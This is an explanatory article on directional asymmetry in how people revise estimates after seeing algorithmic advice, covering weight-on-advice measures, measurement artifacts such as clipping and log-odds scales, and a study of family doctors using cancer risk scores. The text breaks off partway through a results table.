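# Asymmetric Reliance on Algorithmic Advice: Do People Move More Toward a Score Above Their Own Estimate Than Below It?

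## What it means to move toward an algorithm's score

A doctor reads a patient's record and estimates a 20% chance of cancer. A computer program using the same record gives 40%, and the doctor revises the estimate to 30%, closing half of the distance between the two figures. For another patient, the doctor starts at 60% and the program again gives 40%. Lowering the estimate to 50% would again close half of the distance, while lowering it to 55% would close only a quarter.

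Reliance on algorithmic advice is asymmetric if people move a larger share of the way toward an algorithm's figure when it is above their own estimate than when it is below, or the reverse. An algorithm here is any formula or rule that turns information about a case into a figure, from a short points table to a large machine-learning model. The question arises whenever someone can see such a figure while judging, for example, a patient's or defendant's risk, the grade of an essay or the price of a flat.

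The initial estimate is the figure a person gives before seeing the algorithm's output, the score is the number the algorithm shows, and the final estimate is the figure the person gives after seeing the score. The gap is the score minus the initial estimate, which is plus 20 points for the first patient and minus 20 for the second. A score above the initial estimate is upward advice, and a score below it is downward advice. If two doctors disagree about one patient, the same score of 40% can be upward advice for one and downward advice for the other. Upward advice can be good or bad news for the person being scored, since a higher grade is good for a student but a higher risk score is bad for a defendant.

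### Estimate, advice, revision

Psychologists call the procedure behind the example the judge-advisor system and trace it to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The "judge" is the person who must give the final answer, usually a student or an online participant. The judge makes an initial estimate, sees the advisor's, and then makes a final one. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) explains that psychologists already had a large literature on groups of equals and another on individuals deciding alone. Neither fitted a manager with a staff or a client with a lawyer, where one person answers for the outcome and the others only supply opinions. Brehmer and Hagafors had written about such staff work in 1986. Sniezek and Buckley's design allowed researchers to study the effect of the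 advice separately from the rest of the social exchange.

The procedure needs very little equipment. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. In a second round the students saw each question again, together with their own answer and an answer that the computer had drawn at random from 50 that other students had given earlier. They earned a small bonus for each final answer of better than average accuracy, and they never saw the correct dates. Yaniv's sample question asks when the Suez Canal opened, with 1905 as the student's own answer and 1830 as the advisor's. In over 95% of cases the final answer lay between the two figures. On average the students closed 27% of the distance, which on the sample question would mean moving from 1905 to about 1885. (The canal opened in 1869, so a student who simply split the difference would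 have missed by less than two years.)

Replacing the advisor with an algorithm changes little in this set-up, because in many of the experiments the advisor was only a number on a screen. Treffenstädt, who studies how advisors react when judges ignore them, considers that a weakness of the research. It seems a smaller weakness when the advisor is a program. One proposed reason people give human advice at least a little weight is that they want the advisor to keep helping, and that motive should matter less with software.

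People respond to an algorithm's figures largely as the procedure assumes. In *(De)Noise* (2024), an experiment on reducing inconsistency between human decision-makers, participants could revise their estimates after seeing an algorithm's prediction. They moved most of their estimates toward the prediction, left a fair number unchanged and rarely moved any away from it.

### Weight on advice and directional asymmetry

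The usual measure of movement is the weight on advice, which some papers call "influence":

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (score − initial estimate)

It is 0 when the person keeps their own estimate and 1 when they adopt the score. Its values for the doctor's two patients are below, with both possible endings for the second.

| Initial estimate | Score | Gap | Final estimate | Movement | Weight on advice |
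|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | +20 | 30% | +10 | 10 / 20 = 0.5 |
| 60% | 40% | −20 | 50% | −10 | −10 / −20 = 0.5 |
| 60% | 40% | −20 | 55% | −5 | −5 / −20 = 0.25 |

The measure is convenient because it puts forecasts in dollars, dates and probabilities on one scale, and researchers still use it for advice from current AI systems, as in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026). But the minus signs cancel when someone moves down, so the result doesn't show direction. A weight of 0.5 could come from someone who raised their estimate or someone who lowered it, and a researcher who wants to know which has to record the sign of the gap separately.

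Directional asymmetry is the average weight on upward advice minus the average weight on downward advice. It is positive when people close a larger share of the gap for upward advice, negative when they close a larger share for downward advice, and zero when the shares are equal. If the doctor ends at 30% and 50%, the asymmetry is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the doctor ends at 30% and 55%, it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Two patients are too few to show that the doctor favors upward advice, because the doctor may have had better reasons for the second initial estimate. An average over many cases is informative, but the weight on advice still has weaknesses that complicate comparisons between directions, especially when the gap is small.

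Most studies report a single average weight, but very different behaviour can produce the same average. Suppose half the estimates are followed by upward advice and half by downward advice. The average weight is 0.4 if people put 0.5 on upward advice and 0.3 on downward advice, if they put 0.4 on both, or if they put 0.3 on upward advice and 0.5 on downward advice. The asymmetry, which is the upward weight minus the downward weight, is 0.2 in the first case, 0 in the second and −0.2 in the third.

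The average weight people put on advice also depends on how often the score is above their initial estimate. Suppose people always give a weight of 0.5 to scores above their estimates and 0.3 to scores below them. Their average weight is 0.48 if nine in ten scores are above, but 0.32 if only one in ten is. If these were the averages for two scoring tools, a researcher might conclude that people trust the first tool more, when the only difference is that its scores are higher.

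### Aversion, appreciation and over-reliance

Most research on how people treat algorithmic advice has instead tested whether they trust an algorithm less than a human. The best-known answer takes its name from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the paper's first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Beforehand, some watched a statistical model make 15 such predictions and saw the true results, some made their own predictions, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus on ten further students. People who had seen the model perform, and so had seen it err, chose it less often, even though it was more accurate. Across the three studies that used this task, the human forecasters' average error was 15 to 29% larger than the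 model's. Across all five studies, 83% of the participants who had watched the model and the human side by side had seen the model do better, yet this group was still among the least likely to choose it.

Other authors have often cited the paper as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, object that it concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm make mistakes, and that participants who had seen no performance chose the model more often than the human forecaster. Their own experiments used the judge-advisor system. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (one pound below the true weight) and guessed again. In their second guess, they gave the estimate an average weight of 0.45 if they believed an algorithm had produced it, and 0.30 if they believed it came from other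 participants. People also gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm when they forecast song rankings and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers predicted the reverse.

Some of the disagreement comes from what the two groups measured. Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose a forecaster before making the forecasts that counted, so they could not measure whether people adjusted their own estimates up or down toward advice. In the photograph experiment, everyone saw 163 pounds, which was upward advice for participants who had guessed lower and downward advice for those who had guessed higher. The averages of 0.45 and 0.30 combine both directions. Logg and colleagues also tested whether distance from the advice mattered, and found that participants' initial guesses did not correlate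 with the weight they gave the advice. Because everyone saw the same advice, a strong preference for upward advice should have produced higher weights among those who guessed low. The lack of correlation is weak evidence against a large asymmetry in that one task, and the test could easily have missed a modest one.

The direction of advice can also confound studies that were designed to test something else. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) had participants count the people in photographs and labelled the advice as coming from either an algorithm or a crowd of 5,000 people. Participants put more weight on the algorithm's advice, and the difference was larger for harder photographs. In the third experiment, half of the advice was wrong. Participants gave the wrong advice less weight, and the drop was steeper when the advice was labelled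 as an algorithm's. But the wrong advice was always double the true number, so it was upward advice for anyone whose own guess was lower than that. The drop in weight may therefore reflect the direction of the advice as well as its quality.

Recent work no longer treats either algorithm aversion or appreciation as the rule. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes both as dependent on context, and *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes findings that range from aversion to appreciation. In *Advice taking in medical decision making*, Kostopoulou (2026) notes that medical studies do not always find algorithm aversion, and that none has yet directly compared clinicians' preferences for human and algorithmic advice. None of this work settles whether people move more toward a score above their own estimate than toward one below it. An average weight of 0.45 on algorithmic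 advice could reflect weights of 0.45 in both directions, or 0.6 upward and 0.3 downward.

Judging whether people rely on advice too much or too little overall requires a standard for the right amount. When the advisor is a randomly chosen peer, the usual standard is to average the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Logg and colleagues put people's typical movement at 30 to 35% of the distance to the advice. Yaniv attributes this shortfall to people being able to recall the reasons for their own opinion but having no access to the advisor's. When the advisor is an algorithm, the right weight depends on how accurate the algorithm is and on what information the person has that the algorithm does not use. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, summarise earlier research as finding that experts tend to rely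 on advice too little and novices too much.

A person can rely on advice the right amount on average and still weight upward and downward advice very differently. Suppose the best weight in some task is 0.5 in both directions. A person who gives upward advice a weight of 0.7 and downward advice a weight of 0.3 averages 0.5 if the two kinds of advice are equally common. That person would pass any test of average reliance despite giving the advice the wrong weight in almost every case.

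### Estimates, decisions and defaults

The weight on advice applies to numerical estimates, but many algorithms in use produce a recommendation instead, and many people who see a score record only a decision. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) found that the advice in behavioural experiments included both numerical estimates and recommendations of a particular option.

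Yes-or-no decisions measure movement more coarsely than numerical estimates do. If a doctor refers patients above 35%, moving from 20% to 30% gives the score a weight of 0.5 but leaves the decision unchanged, while moving only from 34% to 36% reverses it. Treffenstädt notes that researchers usually measure advice taking in such tasks as the proportion of final decisions that match the advice, and that this measure is precise only with many decisions. It also needs refining to capture direction, because a person who would have said yes anyway matches a "yes" recommendation without having moved. The nearest equivalent to directional asymmetry is the difference between switching rates. If 30 of 100 people who first said no switch after a "yes" recommendation, and 15 of 100 who first said yes switch after a "no", the difference is 15 percentage points.

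In an override, the person starts from the algorithm's value. For example, software fills in a price, and the seller can leave it or type in another. Leaving it counts as full adoption, whether the seller agrees with the price or has not looked at it. The seller's initial estimate is often not recorded, so the researcher sees only the overrides and cannot calculate the gap between estimate and suggestion or the weight on advice. A seller who raises the suggested price has resisted downward advice, because the suggestion was below the seller's own figure. More upward than downward overrides could therefore mean that sellers resist low suggestions more strongly than high ones. It could also mean that sellers resist both equally but the software's prices are usually lower than their own.

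### What the direction changes

In the simplest case, scores fall above and below people's initial estimates equally often and by the same amount. If people close the same share of the gap in both directions, their movements cancel and the average estimate does not change. Otherwise, the average shifts by half the gap times the asymmetry, which is the upward weight minus the downward weight. With gaps of 20 points and weights of 0.5 upward and 0.3 downward, half of the estimates rise by 10 points and half fall by 6, so the average rises by 2 points. The scores cause this rise even though they are, on average, no higher than the initial estimates.

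The average estimate can rise even when people give high and low scores the same weight, so a rise does not by itself show asymmetry. For example, if four out of five scores are 20 points above the initial estimate and the fifth is 20 points below, people who give every score a weight of 0.4 will raise their average estimate by 4.8 points.

The shift affects other people through the decisions based on the estimate. The effect on prices is direct, since a seller who follows high suggestions further than low ones charges more on average. Referral, detention and funding usually depend on a decision threshold, the level of estimated risk (or of promise, for an investor) above which the person acts. For example, a doctor who refers patients above 30% might initially estimate 12% for one patient and 52% for another, while the algorithm gives them 52% and 12%, respectively. With a weight of 0.4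 on both scores, the doctor's final estimates are 28% and 36%, and only the second patient is referred. With a weight of 0.5 on the score above the doctor's estimate and 0.3 on the score below it, the final estimates are 32% and 40%, and the doctor refers both patients, though the average weight is still 0.4.

If the additional patient is healthy, the referral is a false positive, a case treated as high risk in which the event does not happen. If the patient has cancer, the referral avoids a false negative, a case treated as low risk in which the event does happen. A stronger upward pull therefore produces more false positives and fewer false negatives, and a stronger downward pull does the reverse. Whether either pull is a mistake depends on how reliable high and low scores are and how much harm each error does. The number of people affected depends on how many cases lie near the threshold.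 A two-point shift changes many referrals in a clinic where most estimates fall just short of the referral threshold, but none in a clinic where every estimate is either 5% or 80%.

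## How upward and downward movement are compared

The simplest test for asymmetry compares the average weights on upward and downward advice. If every participant received advice in both directions, the researcher can compare the two weights within each person and test whether the typical difference is zero. These comparisons need a lot of data because weights vary so much between responses. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) reports a standard deviation of 0.41 for the weights in an experiment with family doctors and a cancer risk calculator. With that spread, a study needs about 260 independent responses in each direction for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between the average weights.

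A regression can use the same responses without dividing by the gap. The researcher fits

movement = a + b_up × (gap, if positive) + b_down × (gap, if negative) + person effect + case effect

where movement is the final estimate minus the initial estimate. The slope b_up is the number of points people move per point of upward gap, b_down is the same for downward gaps, and the difference between them is the asymmetry. The constant a absorbs any drift common to all second answers. Person and case effects allow for people who revise more than others and for cases that invite more revision. The slopes also give large gaps more influence than a simple average does. If someone moves 5 points on a gap of 10 and 12 points on a gap of 40, the weights are 0.5 and 0.3 and their average is 0.4, but the best-fitting line through zero has a slope of 0.31.

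People may differ in their asymmetry as well as in how much they revise overall, and the statistical model needs to allow for both. This mattered in a dispute about the belief update task, in which people estimate how likely an event is to happen to them, see how common it is among people like them, and estimate again. Burton, Harris and colleagues reported in 2022 that people moved further when a neutral event was less likely than they had thought than when it was more likely. Garrett and Sharot reanalysed the data in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023) and found that the main result depended on a model in which every person had the same asymmetry. Such a model treats one person's many answers as nearly independent, which makes chance differences look significant. Burton and colleagues had used it because a model that let the asymmetry vary between people did not converge.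 They had little data to fit that model, with only about seven neutral events per person in each direction.

### Whether people move and how far

An average weight of 0.5 can come from everyone moving halfway toward the advice, or from half ignoring it and half adopting it fully. Weights of exactly 0 or 1 are common and made up more than half of the doctors' weights in the experiment by Pálfi and colleagues. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, pooled more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people ignored advice more often than they compromised.

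Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, therefore model the response in two parts, and call the result a dual hurdle model. A person first declines the advice (a weight of 0), adopts it (a weight of 1) or decides to compromise. Only a person who compromises then chooses a weight between 0 and 1. If p₀ is the probability of declining, p₁ the probability of adopting and m the average weight among compromises, then

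average weight = p₁ + (1 − p₀ − p₁) × m

The researcher can enter the direction of the advice as a predictor of all three quantities. Suppose people decline 30% of upward advice, adopt 30% and go halfway on the rest, for an average weight of 0.5. They decline 50% of downward advice, adopt 20% and go halfway on the rest, for an average of 0.35. The asymmetry of 0.15 comes entirely from how often people decline, adopt or compromise, so a researcher who looked only at compromises would find no asymmetry. Differences in how often people respond and how far they move can also cancel. If people respond to 40% of upward advice with a weight of 0.75 and to 60% of downward advice with a weight of 0.5, the overall average is 0.3 in both directions.

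Direction may mainly affect whether people move rather than how far they move, since this is true of the source of advice. When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed the experiments of Logg and colleagues, the extra weight on algorithmic advice came from whether people declined, adopted or compromised, not from how far they moved when they compromised. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave crowdworkers identical advice labelled as coming from an AI or from people. The label changed how often participants moved, but those who did move used the advice in much the same way.

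Researchers partly decide what counts as movement. Vodrahalli and colleagues counted a response as movement only if the participant shifted a slider by at least 3.5% of its length, which screens out small slips of the hand. But that rule counts closing half of a 20-point gap as movement and not closing half of a 6-point gap. If a study's downward gaps are usually smaller than its upward gaps, people will seem to ignore downward advice more often.

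### Small gaps and large gaps

Dividing by the gap between the first answer and the advice can produce extreme weights when the gap is tiny. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, give the example of a first answer of 5, advice of 5.001 and a final answer of 5.1, which gives a weight of 100. Adding one such response to 999 others that each have a weight of 0.4 raises the average to about 0.5. If the response followed upward advice, it adds about 0.1 or more to the asymmetry.

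Researchers usually clip weights that fall outside the range from 0 to 1, replacing those below 0 with 0 and those above 1 with 1. Pálfi and colleagues did so for 3% of their responses and dropped another 7% because the doctor's estimate equalled the score, which left the weight undefined. Jayles and colleagues instead removed values outside the range from −1 to 2, about 5% of their data, and Vodrahalli and colleagues allowed weights from −5 to 5.

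Clipping can create an asymmetry even when people ignore the advice. Suppose their second answer is, at random, 5 points higher or lower than their first. With a gap of 5 points, their weights are 1 and −1, which average 0, but clipping turns the −1 into 0 and raises the average to 0.5. With a gap of 20 points, the weights are 0.25 and −0.25, and the clipped average is 0.125. If upward gaps are 5 points and downward gaps are 20, these people show an asymmetry of 0.375. The regression on the gap avoids this problem because it needs no clipping and small gaps have little influence on its slopes.

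Even without noise, the weight people give advice depends on the size of the gap. Yaniv found that people gave distant advice less weight than near advice, but he sorted the gaps into only three classes. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, varied the gap in steps of 5%. In their first experiment, 27 students estimated distances between European capitals. The computer then raised or lowered each estimate by 5% to 75% and presented the result as another person's answer.

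The students ignored the advice closest to their own estimates about 80% of the time, although it made them more confident. They ignored advice much less often once the gap between it and their estimate reached about 20%. Across all six experiments, the weight given to advice rose to a peak at a gap of about 64% of the first estimate and then declined slowly. The rise was clear in every experiment, but the decline was statistically significant in only three. Movement measured in kilometres, calories or years kept growing as the gap widened.

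The students' advice was invented, but Pálfi and colleagues found a similar pattern with real scores. For very small gaps, each extra point of gap added 0.78 points of movement. Their fitted curve implies that this fell to about 0.6 at a gap of 50 points.

Average weights can differ between upward and downward movement even when people treat both directions the same, if the gaps differ in size. Suppose people give a score a weight of 0.5 when it is 10 points from their own estimate and 0.3 when it is 40 points away, in either direction. If three quarters of the upward gaps are 10 points and the rest are 40, and the proportions are reversed for downward gaps, the average weights are 0.45 upward and 0.35 downward. The difference of 0.10 comes only from the mix of gaps. In a later experiment, Schultze and colleagues extended the advice to 150% above the first estimate but only 75% below it,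 because the estimates were distances, which cannot be negative. The average upward weight there would include very long gaps that have no downward equivalent. A fairer comparison matches upward and downward gaps of the same size or lets both regression lines curve.

### Floors and ceilings

Bounded scales make unequal gaps hard to avoid. Burton and colleagues let people answer anywhere from 0% to 100%, but the true frequencies of their events averaged about 30%. For an event with a 30% frequency, a first answer can be 70 points too high but only 30 points too low. If first answers are spread evenly over the scale, the average upward gap is 15 points and the average downward gap is 35. People who always close half of the gap then move up by 7.5 points and down by 17.5 on average. Comparing points of movement would make people seem to rely much more on advice below their own estimate, although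 they give advice a weight of 0.5 in both directions.

The floor at 0% also makes random error raise the average second answer. If someone starts at 3% and random error would move their second answer 5 points up or down with equal chance, they can report 8% but must report 0% instead of −2%. Their second answer then averages 4%, a one-point rise that advice did not cause. The ceiling at 100% lowers the average in the same way.

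Garrett and Sharot repeated the experiment with frequencies between 10% and 70% and answers restricted to between 3% and 77%, which left equal room on both sides. Their 100 participants judged 39 events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, and the analysis used only the events that each participant rated as neutral. Upward and downward movement did not differ in points or in regression slopes. Garrett and Sharot also compared each revision with the one Bayes' rule would prescribe. When they divided the actual revision by the prescribed one, the median was 0.67 upward and 0.46 downward, which favors upward movement. When they subtracted one from the other, they found a difference that they interpreted as favoring downward movement. The result therefore depended on the measure. The study was not preregistered, and Sharot has a stake in the dispute because she helped establish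 the optimistic updating that Burton and colleagues were questioning, but neither limitation affects the arithmetic of the floor.

In the same task, direction can easily be confused with desirability, because good news about a robbery or an illness is always a lower figure. Adding pleasant events, for which good news is a higher figure, should separate the two. In *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, healthy participants moved 12.49 points on average after good news about negative events and 7.98 after bad news. For positive events, they moved 7.82 points after either. A preference for good news and a preference for lower figures explain these averages equally well. If each added about 2.3 points of movement, their effects would add up for negative events and cancel out for positive ones.

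Shah and colleagues had earlier found that people moved their estimates more after good news about negative events, but more after bad news about positive events. In both cases, the larger movement was downward. In *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017), Garrett and Sharot attributed this result to flaws in the method, and in their own experiment they found more movement after good news for both kinds of event.

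### The choice of scale

Whether an upward and a downward movement are equal can also depend on the units. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and equal steps in log-odds multiply the odds by equal factors. Suppose an algorithm gives a patient a 10% risk. One doctor raises an estimate from 5% (log-odds −2.94) to 7.5% (−2.51), and another lowers an estimate from 15% (−1.73) to 12.5% (−1.95). Both move 2.5 percentage points, but the upward movement is about twice as large in log-odds.

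| Initial estimate | Final estimate | Score | Weight in percentage points | Weight in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (−2.944) | 7.5% (−2.512) | 10% (−2.197) | 2.5 / 5 = 0.50 | 0.432 / 0.747 = 0.58 |
| 15% (−1.735) | 12.5% (−1.946) | 10% (−2.197) | −2.5 / −5 = 0.50 | −0.211 / −0.463 = 0.46 |

The asymmetry is 0 in percentage points and 0.12 in log-odds. The doctor who moved up multiplied the odds by 1.54, while the doctor who moved down cut them by only 19%. If both had instead closed half of the gap in log-odds, they would have ended at about 7.1% and 12.3%, with weights in percentage points of 0.42 and 0.54, an apparent downward asymmetry of 0.12. For a score of 90% and initial estimates of 85% and 95%, the signs reverse. Most of the difference between the two scales disappears near 50%, but many of the risks that doctors estimate are well below that.

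Which scale is better depends on the question. Log-odds suit questions about how people weigh evidence, because under Bayes' rule each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Percentage points suit questions about consequences. For example, if one patient's risk estimate rises from 5% to 7.5% and another's falls from 15% to 12.5%, the expected number of cancers between them stays the same.

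The same problem affects quantities with no upper limit, where logarithms are the usual alternative to raw units. Jayles and colleagues asked 216 students to estimate large quantities, showed them one or more estimates from others in their group, and asked again. They used logarithms because people tend to think about large numbers in orders of magnitude. To test for asymmetry, they plotted the weight against the gap and fitted separate lines for figures above and below the students' own. On average, students gave more weight to the figures above.

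Part of that upward pull could come from the logarithmic scale. A student who starts at 1,000, sees 4,000 and averages the two raw numbers will answer 2,500, which closes 66% of the gap in logarithms. If the student instead starts at 4,000 and sees 1,000, the average is the same but closes only 34% of the gap. The upward pull was useful in this task whatever its cause, because the students' first answers were generally too low.

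### High and low anchors

Anchoring is people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just considered, even an irrelevant one. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) recounts the best-known demonstration. Tversky and Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25% on average, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

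Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, measured the size of the anchoring effect. A calibration group first estimated a set of quantities without an anchor. Other participants judged whether each quantity was above or below an anchor, set at the 15th or 85th percentile of the calibration group's answers, and then made their own estimates. According to *What have I just done?*, one question was about the length of the Mississippi, with anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles. The high anchors had a larger effect than the low ones, and some later studies found the same.

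This is the closest result in the anchoring literature to a general upward pull, but the scale may account for some of it. If people's unaided guesses centre on 1,000 miles, a low anchor can lower them by at most 1,000, while a high anchor can raise them by several thousand. Anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles are equally unusual among people's guesses, but the 85th is usually further from the median in miles because guesses about large quantities usually have a long upper tail. The participants who saw an anchor also gave no initial estimate, so the comparison is between groups and can't show how much weight each person gave the advice.

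Collins objects to calling it anchoring bias when people follow an AI's recommendation, because a prediction from a reasonably accurate model is evidence, unlike a number from a spun wheel. For the same reason, finding that people move more toward high irrelevant anchors than low ones doesn't establish that they do the same with algorithmic scores. It does suggest that high numbers may have more influence for reasons unrelated to trust in the source.

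### Drift and selection

People asked the same question twice often give different answers, and an unusually low or high first answer tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a doctor's considered estimate for a patient is 30%, but the first answer happens to be 20% or 40%. Asked again without seeing any score, the doctor moves halfway back toward 30% and says 25% or 35%. If the unseen score is 35%, the doctor who started at 20% appears to have given it a weight of 5/15, or 0.33, and the one who started at 40% appears to have given it a weight of 5/5, or 1. Even though neither doctor received advice, the measured asymmetry is 0.33 − 1, or −0.67.

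Showing people their first answer reduces this drift. Pálfi and colleagues reminded the doctors of their initial estimate and made them retype it if they wanted to keep it, so keeping it took as much effort as changing it. Only 9 of the 3,140 responses moved away from the score. In Garrett and Sharot's belief update experiment, people gave their second estimates in a separate session after going through all the events, which leaves more room for forgetting and drift.

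Selection is harder to remove because upward advice goes to people who started low and downward advice to people who started high, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose a score is 25%, inexperienced doctors start at 10% and give any advice a weight of 0.6, and experienced doctors start at 40% and give any advice a weight of 0.3. The weight on upward advice is then 0.3 higher than the weight on downward advice, although no doctor treats the two directions differently. Person effects help only if the same people receive advice in both directions, and they don't help if the same person is surer of high estimates than of low ones. Confidence matters here, as doctors in the study by Pálfi and colleagues revised less when they had given a narrower range around their first estimate. Showing scores only in certain cases can add further selection.

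### Setting the direction at random

The cleanest design randomly places the score above or below the person's initial estimate, at the same distance. A doctor who says 40%, for example, sees either 60% or 20%. Doctors who receive upward and downward advice then have, on average, the same initial estimates, experience and confidence, so selection can't explain a difference in how far the two groups move. The design works only for initial estimates with enough room on both sides, which for a 20-point gap means those between 20% and 80%. Reversing the direction whenever the advice would fall outside the scale spoils the randomization. Schultze and colleagues did this when students dated events between 1800 and 2013, so students who had guessed a late year received downward advice more often. This did little harm to their study of distance, but it would matter in a test of direction.

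A control group should answer twice without seeing a score, to measure how much estimates change without advice. Suppose that, when the score is 20 points from a person's first estimate, upward advice raises estimates by 10 points and downward advice lowers them by 6, giving weights of 0.5 and 0.3. If the control group's second answers are 2 points higher than their first, the advice moved people by 8 points in each direction, so both corrected weights are 0.4 and there is no asymmetry. The control group has to see the same reminders of its first answers as everyone else, since these affect how much people change their answers.

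Even when advice is randomized, the comparison can depend on whether distance is measured in percentage points or log-odds. For an initial estimate of 25%, scores of 45% and 5% are equally far away in percentage points, but the lower one is about twice as far in log-odds. A study could therefore make some of the advice equally distant in points and some equally distant in log-odds, then calculate the asymmetry on both scales. An upward pull that appears on only one scale is weak evidence about how people treat advice. Equally distant scores may also differ in plausibility. A doctor may reasonably find 5% harder to believe than 45% for a patient with alarming symptoms.

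Such a design usually involves deception, because the score depends on the participant's own answer and a coin toss, not on an algorithm's analysis of the case. To hide this in their first experiment, Schultze and colleagues had students stop a rapid run of numbers with the space bar, supposedly to choose an advisor from 100 earlier participants. Every student got the advisor ranked 7th, and the researchers computed the advice from the student's own estimate. Collins notes that experimental economists forbid deception, partly because it makes participants distrust what experimenters tell them. Distrust would be a particular problem here, because participants who suspect that the scores are invented have good reason to ignore them.

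Milder versions use advice that is closer to real advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues used the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, leaving it unchanged half of the time and otherwise shifting it by 20% of the scale toward or away from the correct answer. Half of the participants still believed that it came from an AI. Jayles and colleagues showed students only real estimates by other group members and varied the rule for selecting them, without telling the students the rule. A researcher could also choose at random between the real outputs of two models, one higher and one lower than the person's estimate, but the two outputs would seldom be equally far from the estimate. An invented risk score could delay a real patient's needed referral, so experiments that set the direction at random have to use written cases.

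## Family doctors and cancer risk scores

Family doctors in England can urgently refer a patient they suspect has cancer, and the health service then aims to have a specialist see the patient within two weeks. Some practices' record systems include QCancer, a program that uses a patient's age, habits, medical history and symptoms to estimate their chance of having an undiagnosed cancer. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) tested how doctors respond to these scores. The same experiment produced Pálfi and colleagues' figures on how much weight doctors gave a cancer risk calculator.

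The researchers expected doctors to be less willing to change a decision when the score was lower than their own estimate than when it was higher, because they would regard a missed cancer as worse than an unnecessary referral. This was the only one of their hypotheses that the results confirmed.

The participants were 150 family doctors and 7 trainees from 124 practices. Each read 20 written cases of patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer, in two sessions at least a day apart. The patients' QCancer scores ran from 0.6% to 57%, but half were below about 4%. For each patient, the doctors estimated how many of 100 similar patients would have bowel cancer. They also rated how likely they were to refer the patient urgently, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 5 (highly likely). They then saw the case again with the score and their first answers, and answered both questions a second time.

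The researchers did not name the program. They told half of the doctors how its developers had built and tested it, and that it distinguished patients with cancer from those without about 90% of the time. Those doctors liked the program more by the end, but the information had no detectable effect on their decisions.

### Changes in the inclination to refer

The doctors' initial estimate was above the score in 2,211 of the 3,140 responses and below it in 714, so downward advice was about three times as common as upward advice. Their inclination to refer changed in 808 responses, or 26%. On the five-point scale, it moved 0.32 points further in the direction of the score when the advice was upward than when it was downward (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.39). The odds of any change were 2.96 times as high after upward advice as after downward advice (2.14 to 4.08).

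The raw counts agree with that model. Inclination rose in 327 responses and fell in 481. If every rise followed upward advice and every fall followed downward advice, the doctors changed their inclination after 46% of upward scores and 22% of downward ones, an odds ratio of about 3.0. (The researchers' text gives different figures, which add up to 446 rises and 362 falls. Those would imply an odds ratio of about 8.5, so the counts of 327 and 481, which come from a table, are probably the right ones.)

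The doctors responded more readily to upward advice, but the scores made them less inclined to refer overall because much more of the advice was downward. Responses in favor of referral fell from 2,177 to 2,122, and responses against rose from 545 to 637. A health service that looked only at these totals would conclude that the program reduces referrals and miss that the doctors resisted its low scores more than its high ones.

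Complete reversals were rare. The doctors switched from not referring to referring in 48 responses (9% of those first against referral) and from referring to not referring in 47 (2% of those first in favor). These percentages exaggerate the asymmetry, because many of the doctors who first favored referral were judging patients with high scores and had no reason to switch.

Some doctors described the same pattern in their written comments. One wrote that a low score from the algorithm did not really affect whether they changed their answers, but a high one did. Another had often ignored a low score after deciding to refer, but would be more likely to be cautious if the algorithm's score was high and their own estimate was low.

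The regression compared upward and downward advice without accounting for the size of the gap. If upward gaps were usually larger, the doctors would have had more reason to change their answers after them. The response scale biases the comparison in the other direction, because doctors who had already answered 5 could not report a stronger inclination to refer, and 69% of the initial answers were 4 or 5. The true asymmetry in inclination could be larger or smaller than the reported one, but an odds ratio of nearly 3 is too large to dismiss easily.

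### Changes in the risk estimates

An asymmetry in the inclination to refer does not show that the doctors gave low scores less weight than high ones when they revised their estimates. Kostopoulou and colleagues reported the average estimates for the responses in which inclination changed. The last two rows below, calculated from those averages, give a rough comparison.

| | Inclination rose | Inclination fell |
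|---|---|---|
| Responses | 327 | 481 |
| Average initial estimate | 12.4% | 22.6% |
| Average score | 31.2% | 3.5% |
| Average final estimate | 27.5% | 7.6% |
| Share of the average gap closed, in percentage points | 15.1 / 18.8 = 0.80 | 15.0 / 19.1 = 0.79 |
| Share closed, in log-odds | 0.85 | 0.61 |

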